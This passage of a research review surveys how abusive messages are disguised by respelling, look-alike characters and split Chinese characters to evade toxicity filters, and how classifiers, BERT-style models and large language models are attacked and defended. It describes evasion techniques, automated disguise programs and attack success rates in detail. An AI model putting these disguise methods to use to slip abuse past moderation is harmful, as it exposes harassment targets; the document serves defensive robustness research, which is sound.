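| Sound codes only | 14% | 2% | 15% | 86% | 84% | 92% |

The sound model is far ahead against ANTHRO, but the test is close to circular. ANTHRO only offers variants with the same sound code as the original, so if ANTHRO and the model compute the codes the same way, the substitution changes little or nothing in the model's input. TextBugger's variants can have different codes. For example, the j in "ignorajt" has a different digit from the n it replaces, so the model receives an unfamiliar code. When the attack can use these variants, it succeeds about as often as it does against plain BERT.

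Adversarial training is the more useful result. It roughly halved ANTHRO's success using a dictionary built from different comments, so a platform with plenty of its own traffic could do the same without anyone else's list. It was also the best defence against the mixed attack, but about seven in ten messages still got through. In the earlier formula, mixing enlarges S(x), the set of permitted disguises, from which the attacker picks the one the filter handles worst.

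These results assume an attacker who can see the filter's scores and try many variants of each word. In an easier test, a program replaced 25% to 50% of the words at random with disguised spellings that people really use. The retrained BERT's precision stayed fairly steady, while the precision of Google's Perspective fell. This test is probably closer to what an ordinary harasser does than the attacks in the table are. Le's team give no scores for the sound model on undisguised messages. Those scores matter because the model can't distinguish an insult from a harmless word with the same code.

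### Real look-alikes

Le's method finds few messages with heavy use of foreign characters. Cooper and colleagues looked for such messages directly. They took 41 offensive English words, replaced one letter at a time with its Cyrillic lookalike, and searched Twitter for the resulting 247 terms. The tweets they found contained 1,281 different non-Latin characters, far more than the search terms did, with about 17 occurrences per tweet. Twitter's software labelled 62% of the tweets as Czech and only 24% as English. People checked a sample of 700 and found that 92% were English. A platform that chose its filter by these labels would have sent most of the tweets to the wrong one.

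The researchers tested seven existing hate-speech models on the sample. F1 scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.52 on the original tweets, and from 0.59 to 0.71 after every foreign character was replaced with the Latin letter it resembled. The researchers then trained the models on the disguised tweets, using four fifths for training and the rest for testing, in rotation. Six of the seven models scored between 0.77 and 0.88, and the other scored 0.41.

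Training also taught the models what these particular annotators counted as hate, and 88% of the hateful tweets were about women, so its apparent advantage over normalising may not come only from learning the disguises. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu (2025) provide a better comparison in *The Lies Characters Tell*. They trained four models on the same 700 tweets, once with the disguised spelling and once after people had restored it. F1 scores were 0.70 to 0.88 on the disguised version and 0.91 to 0.94 on the restored one. So real examples help a great deal, and they help more if a normaliser can clean them first.

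### Korean rules taken from hotel and map reviews

A team can also study real disguises, write down the rules behind them, and have a program apply those rules to any amount of text. Lee and colleagues (a different team from Le's) did this for Korean in their dataset KOTOX. Specialists in Korean linguistics sorted the recurring tricks in hotel and map reviews into twelve rules, which cover sound, shape, borrowing from other scripts, the order and spacing of syllables, and added symbols or emoji.

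The text came from an existing set of 7,555 pairs, each with a toxic sentence and a neutral counterpart. Annotators threw out more than two thirds of the pairs for problems such as wrong labels, which left 2,294. For each pair, the program made three disguised versions, combining two, three and four kinds of disguise respectively, and dropped any that failed its checks. Every entry in KOTOX has four parts: the neutral sentence, the toxic one, and a disguised copy of each. Because KOTOX disguises harmless sentences as well as toxic ones, a filter trained on it can't learn that disguise alone means abuse.

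The table fills out the results given earlier. Each cell gives an F1 score out of 100 on plain text, then on disguised text.

| Extra training | HateBERT (English) | RoBERTa (English) | XLM-R (multilingual) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37 / 36 | 33 / 34 | 79 / 57 |
| Plain Korean | 77 / 66 | 92 / 70 | 95 / 54 |
| Disguised Korean | 77 / 72 | 92 / 85 | 96 / 90 |
| Both | 78 / 71 | 93 / 87 | 96 / 88 |

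None of the three models did worse on plain text after training on disguised text, a better result than most of the English studies found. The scores are only weak evidence of how the models would handle tricks outside the twelve rules.

Lee's team collected 144 real reviews with disguised spelling and had three language models restore the ordinary spelling. Training on KOTOX raised the models' scores from between 6 and 16 to between 22 and 31 on a 100-point measure of overlapping letter sequences, still 5 to 14 points below their scores on KOTOX's own sentences. The team did not run a toxicity test on real posts.

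One of the team's examples reads, in part, "only Koreans can make out", which suggests that the reviewer was trying to shut out foreign hosts and their translation software rather than a harassment filter. People really used these disguises, but harassers may favour others.

### Chinese posts disguised by sound

Guo and colleagues object to all rule-made test sets. They criticise *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), an earlier Chinese benchmark whose sound-alike replacements came from a program. Such programs match pinyin syllables without tones, which the team argue makes the swaps simpler and more predictable than the ones people make. Their own dataset, PCR-ToxiCN, consists of the 500 RedNote posts described earlier. Users made the swaps themselves, although the team reworded the longer posts for copyright reasons. Three native speakers labelled each post, and the team dropped any that made no sense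 without context.

The team tested large language models from 2024 and early 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.672. It caught 136 of the 250 offensive posts and wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless ones. The models failed mostly on posts where one Chinese character stood in for another. Four models scored between 0.44 and 0.59 on those posts, compared with 0.83 or higher on posts where users had switched to Latin letters.

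GPT-4o did a little better when the researchers gave it a toneless pinyin transcription along with the post. It caught 125 offensive posts instead of 109, while false positives rose from 6 to 9. Earlier researchers had judged this method ineffective. It uses the same idea as Le's sound codes, except that the model also sees the original spelling and can rely on it when the sound is misleading.

PCR-ToxiCN works as a test but is very small for training. Only 13 of its offensive posts use digits and 18 mix methods, so one misjudged post in either group changes that group's recall by six to eight points.

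### What a collection leaves out

Collections of disguised spellings go out of date. Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu counted the look-alike characters in the Twitter dataset by year and found new ones every year from 2009 to 2022. Ye's team expect events, memes and TikTok videos to prompt new spellings. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) describes a program meant to keep up by regularly collecting recent tweets and adding new spellings to a database of over two million words. This works only while platforms let researchers collect posts.

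Each collection also covers only one language. ANTHRO's sound codes suit English, and Lee's team warn that their rules may not carry over to other languages. There seems to be no easy way yet to train filters for languages without a collection.

Cooper's team searched Twitter in December 2022, so their dataset contains only tweets that were still online, some of them more than a decade old. It leaves out anything Twitter had deleted or had blocked before anyone saw it. This bias is partly useful to a defender, because the surviving tweets show disguises that worked. But it probably also tilts the sample towards abuse that nobody reported. Platforms have their own records of what they removed, and they could train their filters on those too.

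A developer short of real examples might ask a large language model to write some. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *So let's replace this phrase with insult...*, tried this for a related task, training models to rewrite toxic text politely. Models trained on machine-written abuse did up to 30% worse than those trained on human-written abuse, because the machine-written examples repeated a small set of insults. The study looked at the choice of insults, not their spelling, but a model that varies its insults so little may well vary its disguises as little.

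### Whether to publish the lists

A list of disguised spellings that people use can help train a filter, but it can also help someone get past one. Le and colleagues decided not to release ANTHRO's full dictionary, but promised to publish the code and grant access to the spellings case by case.

Other projects have been more open, including some by the same researchers. Ye, Le and Lee published their checked test sentences, and the CRYPTEXT website lets users look up the respellings of a word, although bulk access requires a token. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025), which unmasks Chinese sound-alikes by combining a map of similar-sounding characters with a list of toxic words, comes with public code and data. Cooper's first team published only tweet ID numbers, partly because of Twitter's rules. The 2025 study released everything, including 2,433 disguised spellings of 982 words. The researchers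 said they would switch to case-by-case access if they learned of misuse, though by then anyone could have downloaded a copy.

Withholding a plain list of spellings probably protects very little. The spellings came from people who were already evading filters, mostly in public, and a sender can make a new one by repeating a letter. None of these teams measured whether evaders use published collections. The benefit to defenders is easier to show, since training on human spellings halved ANTHRO's success. A large platform can build a dictionary from its own comments, as Le's team did for their defence, but a small forum can't, so secrecy hurts small forums most.

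The argument changes with what else is released. A list ranking spellings by how far each one lowers a particular filter's score would save an evader real work, as would a program that disguises whole messages automatically. Lee's team released such a program for Korean. Developers can use it to generate training data, but harassers can also use it to send the same insult in a different disguise each time.

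## Models that read letters, shapes and sounds instead of whole words

Training a filter on disguised spellings, whether programs or people made them, protects it best against similar spellings. Another approach is to change how the model turns text into numbers, so that the numbers for "idi0t" start out close to those for "idiot" even if the model has never processed that spelling.

### Keeping a small change small

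Every classifier turns a message into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and calculates the score from that list. Spelling tricks work because a tiny change in the text can produce a very different list. A well-built model would limit the damage:

|z(x) − z(x′)| ≤ K × d(x, x′)

Here z is the total that the classifier converts into a score, d is the edit distance between the plain and disguised messages, and K is a fixed number. The smaller K is, the less each edit can change the total.

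In the word-based classifier described earlier, altering one letter of "idiot" removes the word's whole weight, so z falls by 3. In the letter-sequence version, one altered letter breaks at most three sequences worth 0.6 each, so z falls by at most 1.8. This probably explains much of why the letter-based detectors in Gröndahl's tests withstood respelling better than the word-based ones. In the sound-code model that Le's team built, a respelling with the same code does not change z at all. But K can also be too small, because a filter still has to tell "idiot" from "idiom".

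Models that split words into fragments have no useful limit of this kind. In a test reported in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026), a RoBERTa filter's F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.76 when a program randomly deleted 15% of the characters in 3,000 tweets.

### Learning to repair damaged words

*Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) presents an attack on toxicity filters and a model meant to withstand it. The attacker can't see the filter's weights or scores, but can download public comments that people have already labelled.

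The attack first needs a list of words worth disguising. The researchers trained a logistic regression classifier on 1.8 million labelled comments and kept the 50,000 words with the strongest link to toxicity. "Idiot" came top. Whenever a listed word appears in a test comment, a program picks one of three changes at random:

- It scrambles the inner letters, as in "idoit".
- It gives each letter a 20% chance of becoming a look-alike from another alphabet.
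- It substitutes the most similarly spelled word in a vocabulary, which often looks like a common misspelling.

The program also copies runs of harmless words from the comment and adds them to the end. "You are an idiot, go back to school" might become "you are an idoit, go back to school go back to school".

Ten people rated 200 comments, half of them toxic, to check that the abuse survived the changes. Each comment was rated twice in its original form and twice in its altered form, and nobody rated both forms. The original had the higher average rating for 28 comments (14%), and the difference between the two forms was not statistically significant. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than the 14% suggests, because if all 28 comments were among the 100 toxic ones, the changes would have softened more than a quarter of the abuse.

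The defence is a denoising autoencoder, a model that learns by repairing damaged input. Its training works like this:

1. A program alters 70% of the words in ordinary text, using the same kinds of change as the attack, and hides one word in ten.
2. A network whose small filters slide along the letters turns each word into numbers, so the model needs no fixed list of words to recognise.
3. Further layers adjust each word's numbers according to the rest of the sentence.
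4. The model predicts the original word, and training adjusts the weights until its predictions improve.

The third step matters because some disguises are real words. "Duck" can be a bird or a stand-in for a swear word, and only the sentence shows which. The researchers then feed the model's internal numbers, rather than its predicted words, to a toxicity classifier. A spelling corrector must output either "idol" or "idiot" for "idot", but these numbers can reflect both possibilities.

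The table shows recall on Wikipedia comments. FastText and ELMo are older ways of turning words into numbers, and both use letters.

| Filter | Plain | Disguised | Disguised, after adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on words | 0.822 | 0.344 | 0.632 |
| FastText | 0.902 | 0.485 | 0.643 |
| ELMo | 0.887 | 0.569 | 0.696 |
| BERT | 0.914 | 0.604 | 0.765 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 0.894 | 0.597 | 0.733 |
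| BERT and autoencoder averaged | not reported | 0.725 | 0.799 |

Reading letters is evidently not enough on its own, since ELMo builds every word from its letters and its recall still fell by more than a third. The autoencoder's recall was no better than BERT's in either disguised column, although it ranked the disguised comments slightly better before adversarial training (an AUC of 0.918 against 0.901). Its own training had also used the same kinds of damage, an advantage that is not visible in the middle column.

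Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing which kinds of changes attackers make. They argue that only a limited number of changes keep a word readable, and that the defender at least doesn't need the attacker's word list. This argument is fair for scrambled letters and look-alike characters, but less convincing for the human-written spellings that Le's team collected, which followed no fixed rules.

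Averaging the two models' scores gave the best recall, but partly by flagging more messages. Without adversarial training, the average had a recall of 0.725, compared with about 0.6 for either model alone, but its F1 score was slightly lower than theirs, so its precision must have been lower too. After adversarial training, the average had higher recall than BERT and a higher F1 score (0.628 against 0.614).

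Adversarial training also made both models worse at classifying plain comments. BERT's F1 score fell from 0.685 to 0.653 and the autoencoder's from 0.677 to 0.651. Recall barely changed, going from 0.914 to 0.904 for BERT and from 0.894 to 0.912 for the autoencoder, so the loss was nearly all in precision. Calculated from these scores, precision fell from about 0.55 to 0.51 for both models, which means they wrongly flagged more harmless comments.

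The two models failed on different parts of the attack. These are their recall figures on Wikipedia comments when the researchers applied each part separately:

| Change to the comment | BERT | BERT, adversarially trained | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, adversarially trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered letters only | 0.608 | 0.697 | 0.642 | 0.706 |
| Added harmless words only | 0.882 | 0.904 | 0.810 | 0.882 |

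Altered letters break up the word fragments that BERT reads. The autoencoder was trained on altered letters, but added words weaken it more than they weaken BERT. The researchers suggest this is because its classifier reads the words in order, whereas BERT compares all of them with one another, but they leave the question open.

On a second test set, of 860 tweets, the autoencoder was clearly better. After adversarial training, its recall on disguised tweets was 0.596, against 0.446 for BERT. Averaging the two models' outputs raised recall only to 0.604, so BERT added almost nothing.

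### Letters as pictures

People can read "1d10t" because a 1 looks like an i. Most models start with random numbers for each character and adjust them according to how the character is used, so the numbers don't record its shape. Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, found that even after a model had trained on a billion words, the characters it treated as closest to "i" were mostly unrelated Chinese characters.

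They replaced these learned numbers with numbers taken from pictures. Their program draws each character on a 24-by-24 pixel grid and records the brightness of each pixel, which gives 576 numbers. Characters with similar shapes therefore have similar numbers. They kept these numbers fixed while training a version of ELMo on top of them.

For example, on a coarser grid, three squares wide and five tall, an l drawn down the middle column covers five squares. A 1 covers the same five plus three more for its flag and base. An x covers nine squares but shares only one with the l. A standard measure of similarity divides the number of shared squares by the square root of the product of the two characters' totals. It gives 5/√(5 × 8) = 0.79 for l and 1, but 1/√(5 × 9) = 0.15 for l and x.

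The method compares characters by the position of their dark pixels. If an l drawn as a single vertical line moves one pixel column to the right, its similarity to the original drops to 0, though a reader would still see an l. Eger's team note the same weakness with small raised letters, which their picture-based method places far from the normal ones. *Visual Attack and Defense on Text* (2020) points out the opposite problem, that many of a character's nearest neighbours by picture don't look like it to people.

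To test whether the pictures kept disguised text close to the original, Eger's team replaced some characters in 1,000 toxic-comment sentences with variants such as accented or raised letters. They then checked how often the model's numbers for the original sentence were closer to those for the disguised version than to those for an unrelated sentence.

| Share of characters replaced | ELMo with pictures | ELMo with learned numbers |
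| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 98% | 84% |
| 40% | 81% | 38% |
| 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 100% | 34% | 1% |

This is direct evidence that pictures make a representation steadier, but the gains on tasks were much less consistent. Pictures helped a great deal in predicting pronunciation, where the model works letter by letter, but slightly hurt performance on two grammar tasks. The team suspect that the layers above the pictures dampen their effect, since the average difference in similarity between the two models was small.

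Pictures worked best when combined with adversarial training. With half the characters replaced, adversarial training alone raised accuracy on grammar labelling by about 12 points, while adding pictures brought the gain to about 20 points.

The researchers also tried a much simpler use of the same pictures, a rule that replaces every unusual character with the ordinary letter whose picture is most similar. This normaliser undid simple accents almost perfectly. It also beat feeding the pictures to the model without adversarial training. On the more varied disguises, pictures plus adversarial training beat the rule, except on toxic comments, the task closest to harassment filtering.

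For one abusive comment in the paper, the better defence depended on the disguise. The model's scores for six kinds of toxicity added up to 3.29 for the original comment and 0.11 after accents were added. Pictures with adversarial training raised the total to 2.05, and the rule raised it to 3.57. With more varied look-alikes, the total was 0.82 without a defence, 3.16 with pictures and adversarial training, and 1.69 with the rule.

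### Perspective's byte-level model

*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that takes in bytes, the units in which computers store text, and has no fixed vocabulary. A letter on an English keyboard is one byte, and a Cyrillic letter is two.

Working byte by byte is slow, because "you idiot" is nine bytes but might be only two tokens. The model therefore learns to group bytes. It divides the message into blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. In "you idi0t", the 0 belongs to the blocks "0", "i0", "i0t" and "idi0". A small scoring network gives each block a weight, and the model takes the weighted average of the blocks. It then averages neighbouring positions, which halves the length of the text that the remaining layers have to process.

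An ordinary tokeniser splits a text in one way, using a vocabulary its developers fix before training. Here the weights that group letters are part of the model, so training on new text can change the grouping. The team pre-trained the model to fill gaps in text, then trained it to score toxicity. Half of the pre-training text came from web pages and half from a pool of about 4.6 billion comments and messages.

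For the disguise test, they gave each letter in a set of English comments a given probability of being replaced with a look-alike, chosen at random from a handmade list. Vowels could also become asterisks or disappear. At a probability of 10% per letter, "idiot" has a 59% chance of staying unchanged (0.9⁵). That chance falls to 17% at 30% and 3% at 50%.

Without any training on disguised text, the byte-level model scored about the same as the other models on plain text and higher at every level of disguise, though all the models got worse as the level rose. The researchers then trained two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters disguised. The byte-level model recovered fully, to an AUC of 0.860. Google's mT5, a multilingual model that uses word fragments, reached 0.845, about 0.02 below its score on plain text.

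The byte-level design helped, but only modestly once both models had been trained on disguised text. Lees and colleagues say they didn't intend their random replacements to imitate real evasion. Someone who disguises only the insult leaves more of the context intact than random replacement does, but a defender can't count on having that person's substitutions to train on.

The design also let one model handle many languages. In twelve of them, the larger version averaged an AUC of 0.919, against 0.840 for a BERT model with its own vocabulary of 200,000 fragments. BERT was slightly better in English (0.982 against 0.977). In December 2021, Perspective began using the byte-level model for ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Hindi. English stayed on the older system, with the new model available only as an experimental score.

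According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, because there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Outside developers will then lose access to it.

### What a guarantee against edits promises

All the results so far show how a filter did against particular disguises, whereas a certified guarantee covers every possible change up to a certain size. If a filter has a certified radius of r for a message, no set of r or fewer edits to that message can change its label. The edits are usually the single-character changes that edit distance counts. The guarantee also covers disguises that nobody has thought of yet, as long as they stay within r edits.

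The inequality at the start of this section gives one way to prove this. If a message's total is above the threshold by some margin, and each edit can lower the total by at most K, the filter will still catch the message after up to margin ÷ K edits, rounded down. In the letter-sequence filter, "you idiot" has a total of 1.5, the threshold is 0 and K is 1.8. Since 1.5 ÷ 1.8 rounds down to 0, there is no guarantee, and "you idi0t" does get through. The filter would still catch a message with a total of 4 after any two edits.

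Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, worked out how to calculate K for a neural network that reads characters through sliding filters, by finding a limit for each layer and multiplying the limits together. During training they divide each layer's output by its limit, which keeps K at or below 1. Checking a message then takes a single pass through the network and a fraction of a second.

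The table shows accuracy on three kinds of text, none of them harassment. To find out how many texts could withstand any single edit, the researchers tried every possible edit, up to 85,686 for a news item. Trying every combination of two edits would have taken too long, so they used a strong attack instead.

| Text | Plain | Withstood any one edit | Proved for one edit | Withstood a two-edit attack | Proved for two edits |
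| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News items, by topic | 74.8% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7% | 45.2% | 18.7% | 26.1% | 1.8% |
| Long articles, real or fake news | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 75.3% |

The proofs miss many messages that are safe from such edits, because multiplying the layers' limits overstates how much an edit can change the network's output. The method also greatly reduces accuracy. The same kind of network, trained normally, scored 86% to 89% on film-review sentences, but the team could prove nothing about its robustness. Short texts, which include most insults, are the hardest to certify because a single character makes up more of them.

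The calculation doesn't cover transformers, the design behind BERT and large language models. Their tokenisers would need their own K, and a standard transformer has no finite K. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such guarantees, still describes the method as "a first step" in applying them to text.

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works with any classifier, including transformers. It makes many copies of a message, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability p, has the classifier label every copy, and takes a vote over the labels. If an attacker has replaced r words, the deletions remove all of them from a given copy with probability pʳ, and that copy then shows no trace of the attack. The attacker can therefore shift each label's share of the vote by at most 1 − pʳ.

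If p is 0.9 and the classifier calls 95% of the copies abusive, replacing five words can lower that share by at most 41 percentage points, which leaves "abusive" with a majority of at least 54%. Replacing six words could lower it by 47 points, to 48%, so the certified radius is five words. The program estimates the vote from a sample, so the guarantee holds with 95% confidence. Each prediction in the tests used 1,000 copies.

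The median certified radius ranged from two words, for news items averaging 38 words, to eight, for articles averaging 385. Accuracy on plain text fell by 0.2 to 5.2 points. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) later made the deletion rate rise with the length of the text. This increased the average radius by more than 50%, with most of the gain on long texts.

Counting whole words suits some disguises better than counting characters. The table shows how many edits turn "you are an idiot" into each version.

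| Disguised message | Character edits | Whole-word edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| you are an idi0t | 1 | 1 |
| you are an idoit | 2 | 1 |
| you are an 1d10t | 3 | 1 |
| you are an i.d.i.o.t | 4 | 1 |
| you are an i d i o t | 4 | 5 |
| youareanidiot | 3 | 4 |

Half of these need four edits by at least one of the two ways of counting, and disguising a second word adds more. Senders have no reason to stay under the limit, because people can still read messages that go well over it.

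A guarantee for whole words would treat any respelling of "idiot" that adds no spaces as one edit, but it would also treat replacing "idiot" with "artist" as one edit. A filter with a certified radius of one word for "you are an idiot" would therefore have to flag "you are an artist" as well. This means an accurate filter can't guarantee its verdict against even a one-word change when the abuse depends on a single word. Deleting words at random has the same problem. At a deletion rate of 0.9, nine in ten copies of "you are an idiot" no longer contain the insult, so a classifier that judged each copy correctly would let the message through by majority vote.

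Character edits leave a filter a little more room to catch disguised insults without flagging harmless text, because most strings one letter away from an insult are not words. Some are, though, and "what a fool" is one edit from "what a pool".

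## Large language models as moderators of disguised abuse

Readers can easily understand "f00l" in "you absolute f00l" from the surrounding words. Large language models can use the same context, and their training data includes many examples of leetspeak and typing errors. They can often judge disguised messages correctly without any special training.

### Rebuilding a word from its pieces

The fragments into which a language model splits "idi0t" reach it as lists of numbers that contain no letters, but models nevertheless pick up how their fragments are spelled. *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer* (2025) tested a fairly small Google model, Gemma 2 9B, on 814 English words that its vocabulary stores whole, and it spelled out 97.4% of them. (The same model often reported letters that weren't in a word at all when the task was to reason about single letters,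 so this knowledge is patchy.)

Spelling alone can't settle whether "idot" means "idiot", "idol" or "dot". The ideal reader would combine the letters with the context:

P(word | letters, context) ∝ P(word | context) × P(letters | word)

The first factor is how likely the word is at that point in the sentence, and the second is how likely someone who meant that word is to type those letters. With made-up figures for two sentences:

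| Intended word | Chance of typing it "idot" | Chance of the word in "you ___" | Result | Chance of the word in "my favourite pop ___" | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| idiot | 1% | 20% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| idol | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 30% | 99.3% |
| dot | 0.2% | 0.05% | under 0.1% | 0.01% | under 0.1% |

A language model can learn to do this sum in training without anyone programming it in. It is trained to predict the next token in text full of misspellings, and it predicts better if it weighs letters against context. It does this through attention, which updates the numbers for a token in each layer by mixing in numbers from the tokens before it. By the time the model has processed the "t" of "idi0t", the numbers there can reflect "idi", "0" and "you are such an".

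Disguised spelling makes moderation harder for large language models because it breaks words into unfamiliar fragments. *perturber* (2026), a paper on a tool that alters text to test models, notes that invisible characters also add tokens between these fragments.

### How much noise a model can read through

In 2025, researchers tested an extreme case by inserting invisible characters after every character in school mathematics problems. The table shows what share of them five models solved.

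| Model | Plain | One inserted after each character | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94% | 89% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96% | 82% | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95% | 66% | 34% | 20% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% | 43% | 5% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 10% | 1% | 1% |

All five are about equally good at the plain problems, so ordinary test scores say almost nothing about this ability.

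Splitting the text into single characters hardly affected performance, except in very small models. Inserting noise lowered it much more, especially when there was more noise or the noise was less regular. The models that coped seem to have used two methods, one of which was to write out a clean copy of the problem and then solve the copy. Llama rarely did this unprompted, but when the researchers showed it a worked example, its score with one inserted character rose from 10% to 51%. It solved 80% of the problems it had copied correctly and 22% of those it had copied with mistakes.

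The other way of cleaning the text happens inside the network. Some attention heads attended mainly to the real characters. The model's internal representations of the noisy text stayed fairly close to those of the clean text at first, then drifted away as the text got longer. A model that had worked out a rule such as "ignore every second character" would not drift, so the cleaning is probably approximate, with errors that build up.

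That is encouraging for moderation, which is likely to be easier than the test because most messages are short and the model needs only the gist of an insult, not every figure in a sum. A normaliser can also delete invisible characters with little computation before the text reaches the model, so there is little reason to rely on the model to handle them.

### Respelled words and code words in English

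A more recent English test covers disguises that people type by hand, though in COVID-19 misinformation rather than harassment. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) started with 20 false statements of 10 to 15 words each. GPT-4o picked out the words that mattered most to its verdict, and a researcher altered one to five of them in seven different ways, producing 700 messages. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, then judged whether each message contained misinformation.

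Respelling words did little to get statements past the models. With letters swapped for digits and symbols in five words, six of the seven models still caught at least half of the statements, and GPT-4o mini caught over 80%. Five of the seven did equally well against sound-alike spellings such as "Kovit". Code words worked much better. Depending on the model, roughly two to four were enough to make it miss half of the statements. Fillies and colleagues say the difference arises because substitutions such as "@" for "a" and "3" for "e" are so widely used that the models have learned them.

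The team also asked the models to restore the altered words. When emoji replaced words, all seven models kept flagging statements well after they could no longer restore most of the words. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, could not restore most of the words after a single replacement, but it took about three replacements to make it miss half of the statements. A model can evidently judge a sentence from the words that remain.

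I think these results are encouraging for harassment moderation, but the evidence is weak. All 700 messages were misinformation, so a model that flagged anything odd-looking would have scored well, and no human readers checked whether the heavier disguises were still legible. Disguised insults may also be harder to recognize, because an insult can be a single word, while a false claim about masks spreads its meaning over several.

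### Twelve models on altered Chinese characters

SinoGlyphBench, published in September 2026, tests Chinese abuse in much more detail. Wang and colleagues took 980 messages from existing collections, including the RedNote posts that Guo's team gathered, and altered the characters in two ways. One splits a character into its parts, as when 树 ("tree") is written 木又寸. The other also replaces parts with look-alikes from other scripts. For example, 加 ("add") consists of 力 and 口, which look almost the same as the Japanese letters カ ("ka") and ロ ("ro").

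Each message came in four versions: plain, with only the key words altered (those that decide the label, such as the insult itself), with only the other words altered, and with both altered. To check that people could still read the altered text, two annotators looked at 572 altered characters, one at a time and without context, and identified the original 99% of the time.

Twelve models labelled each version of a message as hostile to a group, abusive to a person, harmless, or too unclear to judge. The first two labels count as abuse. There were 176,916 comparisons, each between a model's answers to the altered and plain versions of a message under the same conditions. Altering the characters raised the share of abuse the models missed by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other messages they wrongly flagged by 4.7 points.

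| Altered part | Fall in accuracy (points) | Correct decisions that survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Key words only | 4.4 | 77.3% |
| Everything else | 2.1 | 81.6% |
| Both | 8.5 | 68.3% |
| All comparisons | 5.0 | 75.7% |

Altering everything raised the share of missed abuse by 12.5 points. The gap between the first two rows stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for how many characters had changed, so the effect depends on which words a sender disguises as well as how many characters change. The share of messages wrongly flagged rose by about 5 points in both cases.

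Accuracy fell by only 5 points, even though the models lost a quarter of their correct decisions, because they also got some messages right only after the spelling was disguised. In the paper's results by label, the models labelled the plain message correctly in about 503 of every 1,000 comparisons. After the change, they still got 381 of those right, along with 72 that they had previously got wrong.

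A score of about 50% on plain text is poor, though the labels partly explain it. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 messages, with an agreement score of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then settled the disagreements by review. Missed abuse rose by 7.5 points for personal insults, the category closest to "idiot", and by 5.6 points for hostility towards groups.

The averages hide very large differences between models. The next table gives the share of each model's correct decisions that stayed correct when every character was altered, using a balanced subset of 157 messages. Each figure rests on only about 90 to 110 messages, so small gaps mean little.

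| Model | Split characters | Look-alikes | Look-alikes, with a warning in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% | 65% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% | 54% |

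Splitting characters barely affected Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance, so a language model can in principle handle this disguise. The models tested all date from spring 2026 or earlier. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer and stronger in general, but no comparable test of them seems to have appeared yet. Given the mathematics results above, that general ability may not carry over to this task.

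### Reading, recovering and judging

The models had to copy the text exactly as displayed, state the message they thought the writer intended, and give a short interpretation and a label. This let Wang's team sort each answer on altered text by the first step that went wrong. About 25% of the answers failed at reading the text, 12% at recovering the message and 33% at judging it, while 30% were right at every step.

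These shares depend on the cut-off for a correct reading. The main analysis counted a reading as wrong if it was less than 85% similar to the displayed text. Reading errors rose from 17% of answers at the loosest cut-off to 34% at the strictest, while judging errors fell from 39% to 27%.

The reading share looks worse than it is for two reasons. A model that corrected the spelling while copying a message would count as having misread it, even though the correction would help a moderator. The models also gave the right label on about 45% of the altered messages but got every step right on only 30%, so about a third of their correct verdicts followed a faulty copy or reconstruction, much as in the English emoji test. The judging share is also inflated, because the models disagreed with the reference labels on about half of the plain messages too. Better character recognition would not fix those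 errors.

### Warning the model, or showing it a picture

The simplest defence is to tell the model that the text may be disguised. Wang's team added a warning that listed common tricks, such as sound-alikes, split characters and inserted symbols, and explained that disguise is not itself a violation. On the balanced subset, averaged over all twelve models and the three kinds of alteration, the share of correct decisions that stayed correct after the text was altered rose from 76.2% to 77.6% for look-alikes and from 83.6% to 84.6% for split characters.

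The warning's effect varied widely between models. When every character was replaced with a look-alike, it raised GPT-5.4 mini's score by 17 points and GPT-5.5's by 10, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 5. In the easier case where only the key words were split, GPT-5.5 kept 94% of its correct decisions without the warning and 83% with it. In tests on two models from the Intern family, the warning helped less when worked examples of altered characters were added. A platform would have to test the prompt on its own model, and again after each update.

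People read these disguises by their shape, so showing models the text as an image might help. Across the ten models that accept images, switching from text to images raised the share of correct decisions that survived the disguise from 76% to 81% for look-alikes, but lowered it from 83% to 78% for split characters. An image preserves the resemblance between カロ and 加, but split characters look split in either format, and the model must also recognise them by sight.

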